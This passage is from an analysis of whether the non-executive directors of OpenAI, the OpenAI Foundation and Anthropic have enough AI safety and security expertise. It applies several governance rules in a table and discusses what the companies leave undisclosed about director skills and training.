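Some of these ratings are close to guesses. Razavi is the hardest to rate, because Palazzolo gives only the name of her firm. A venture capitalist who has followed Anthropic for years may know a great deal about AI or mostly about the company's revenue. Anthropic notes that Hastings has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft and praises his commitment to tackling AI's effects on society, but neither his board service nor that commitment shows whether he could interpret a safety test. The "some" ratings for Taylor and D'Angelo are generous, since a person can sell AI products for years without learning how a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities.

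The four fields also leave out some experience that an AI developer would be foolish to ignore. Desmond-Hellmann led the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs at Genentech, according to Inside Philanthropy, so she knows what it takes to prove that a risky product is safe enough to use. Narasimhan knows this too.

Kolter's security rating needs careful interpretation for a different reason. He studies how to stop people from manipulating a model into misbehaving. Stopping a foreign intelligence service from bribing an employee to copy the model requires different knowledge, which Nakasone is much more likely to have.

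### Four rules applied

Only some of the rules discussed so far produce a clear result for these boards. For the specialist requirements, the table below counts only non-executives with a vote on the board being assessed, and treats an "extensive" rating as enough.

| Rule | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bar: every director has basic knowledge of all four fields | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
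| Collective test: at least one specialist in each field | Passes | No AI safety specialist | No AI safety or security specialist |
| Combined rule: basic AI knowledge for all, and a specialist in each field | Has the specialists, but the minimum is unproven | Fails | Fails |
| Stricter combined rule: as above, with two specialists each in AI safety and security | One short in security | Two short in AI safety, one in security | Two short in each |

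The biographies cannot show whether each director meets the individual bar. None of the 17 demonstrates basic knowledge of all four fields, and most omit at least two. All 17 directors might pass a modest test, or half might fail. Finding out would require going through a safety report with each of them.

The collective test is easier to apply, because a career in AI safety or security usually appears in a director's biography. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board passes because it covers every field, but the company's board, which votes on budgets and contracts, lacks a specialist in AI safety because the two people who could fill that role are only observers. This gap matters less for releases than it would at another company, since the Foundation's committee can stop a release.

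OpenAI's security expertise depends on Nakasone. If he left, neither board would have anyone who had defended large systems against determined attackers. The Foundation would still pass the collective test if it lost either Kolter or Christiano, but not if it lost both.

Anthropic's board falls short in more areas, and filling the vacant seat would probably close only one gap, because few people have both tested models for deception and run the defence of a major network. Anthropic would then need to replace a director or add a seat. The trust's national security expertise can't fill the gap, because Fontaine doesn't sit on the board and would not vote on a release. If Dario Amodei is counted, the board has a specialist in AI safety but still lacks one in security.

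The test doesn't count the qualities the trust was looking for, which a supporter of Anthropic's choices could call unfair. Anthropic praised Liddell for his judgement and experience, and a board of people with good judgement may notice an evasive answer that a specialist would miss. Anthropic has had an empty seat since May, though, so it could add a specialist without replacing a director chosen for those qualities.

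### What the companies don't publish

Neither company appears to have published a skills matrix, the results of a board evaluation or an account of how it trains new directors. OpenAI's page describes its control and ownership structure in detail, but not how it decides that a director is competent. Both companies announce appointments with a biography and praise from colleagues. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether Vélez has learned to read a safety report since July, or whether Hastings could explain why Anthropic changed its account of the incidents.

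Training is the most urgent of the three to disclose, because new directors may have little time to learn. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, though he thinks it could take from several months to several years. The draft EU guidelines allow up to a year for closing a gap in knowledge. If OpenAI is right, a director who took the full year would spend two-thirds of those 18 months catching up.

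Anthropic will soon have to disclose somewhat more, because listed companies must tell shareholders why they chose each director. OpenAI would have to do the same if it sold shares to the public. But companies can easily meet this requirement with labels such as "technology" and "leadership". Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors. Shareholders will probably have to ask at the annual meeting to find out which non-executive directors could find a flaw in a safety test.
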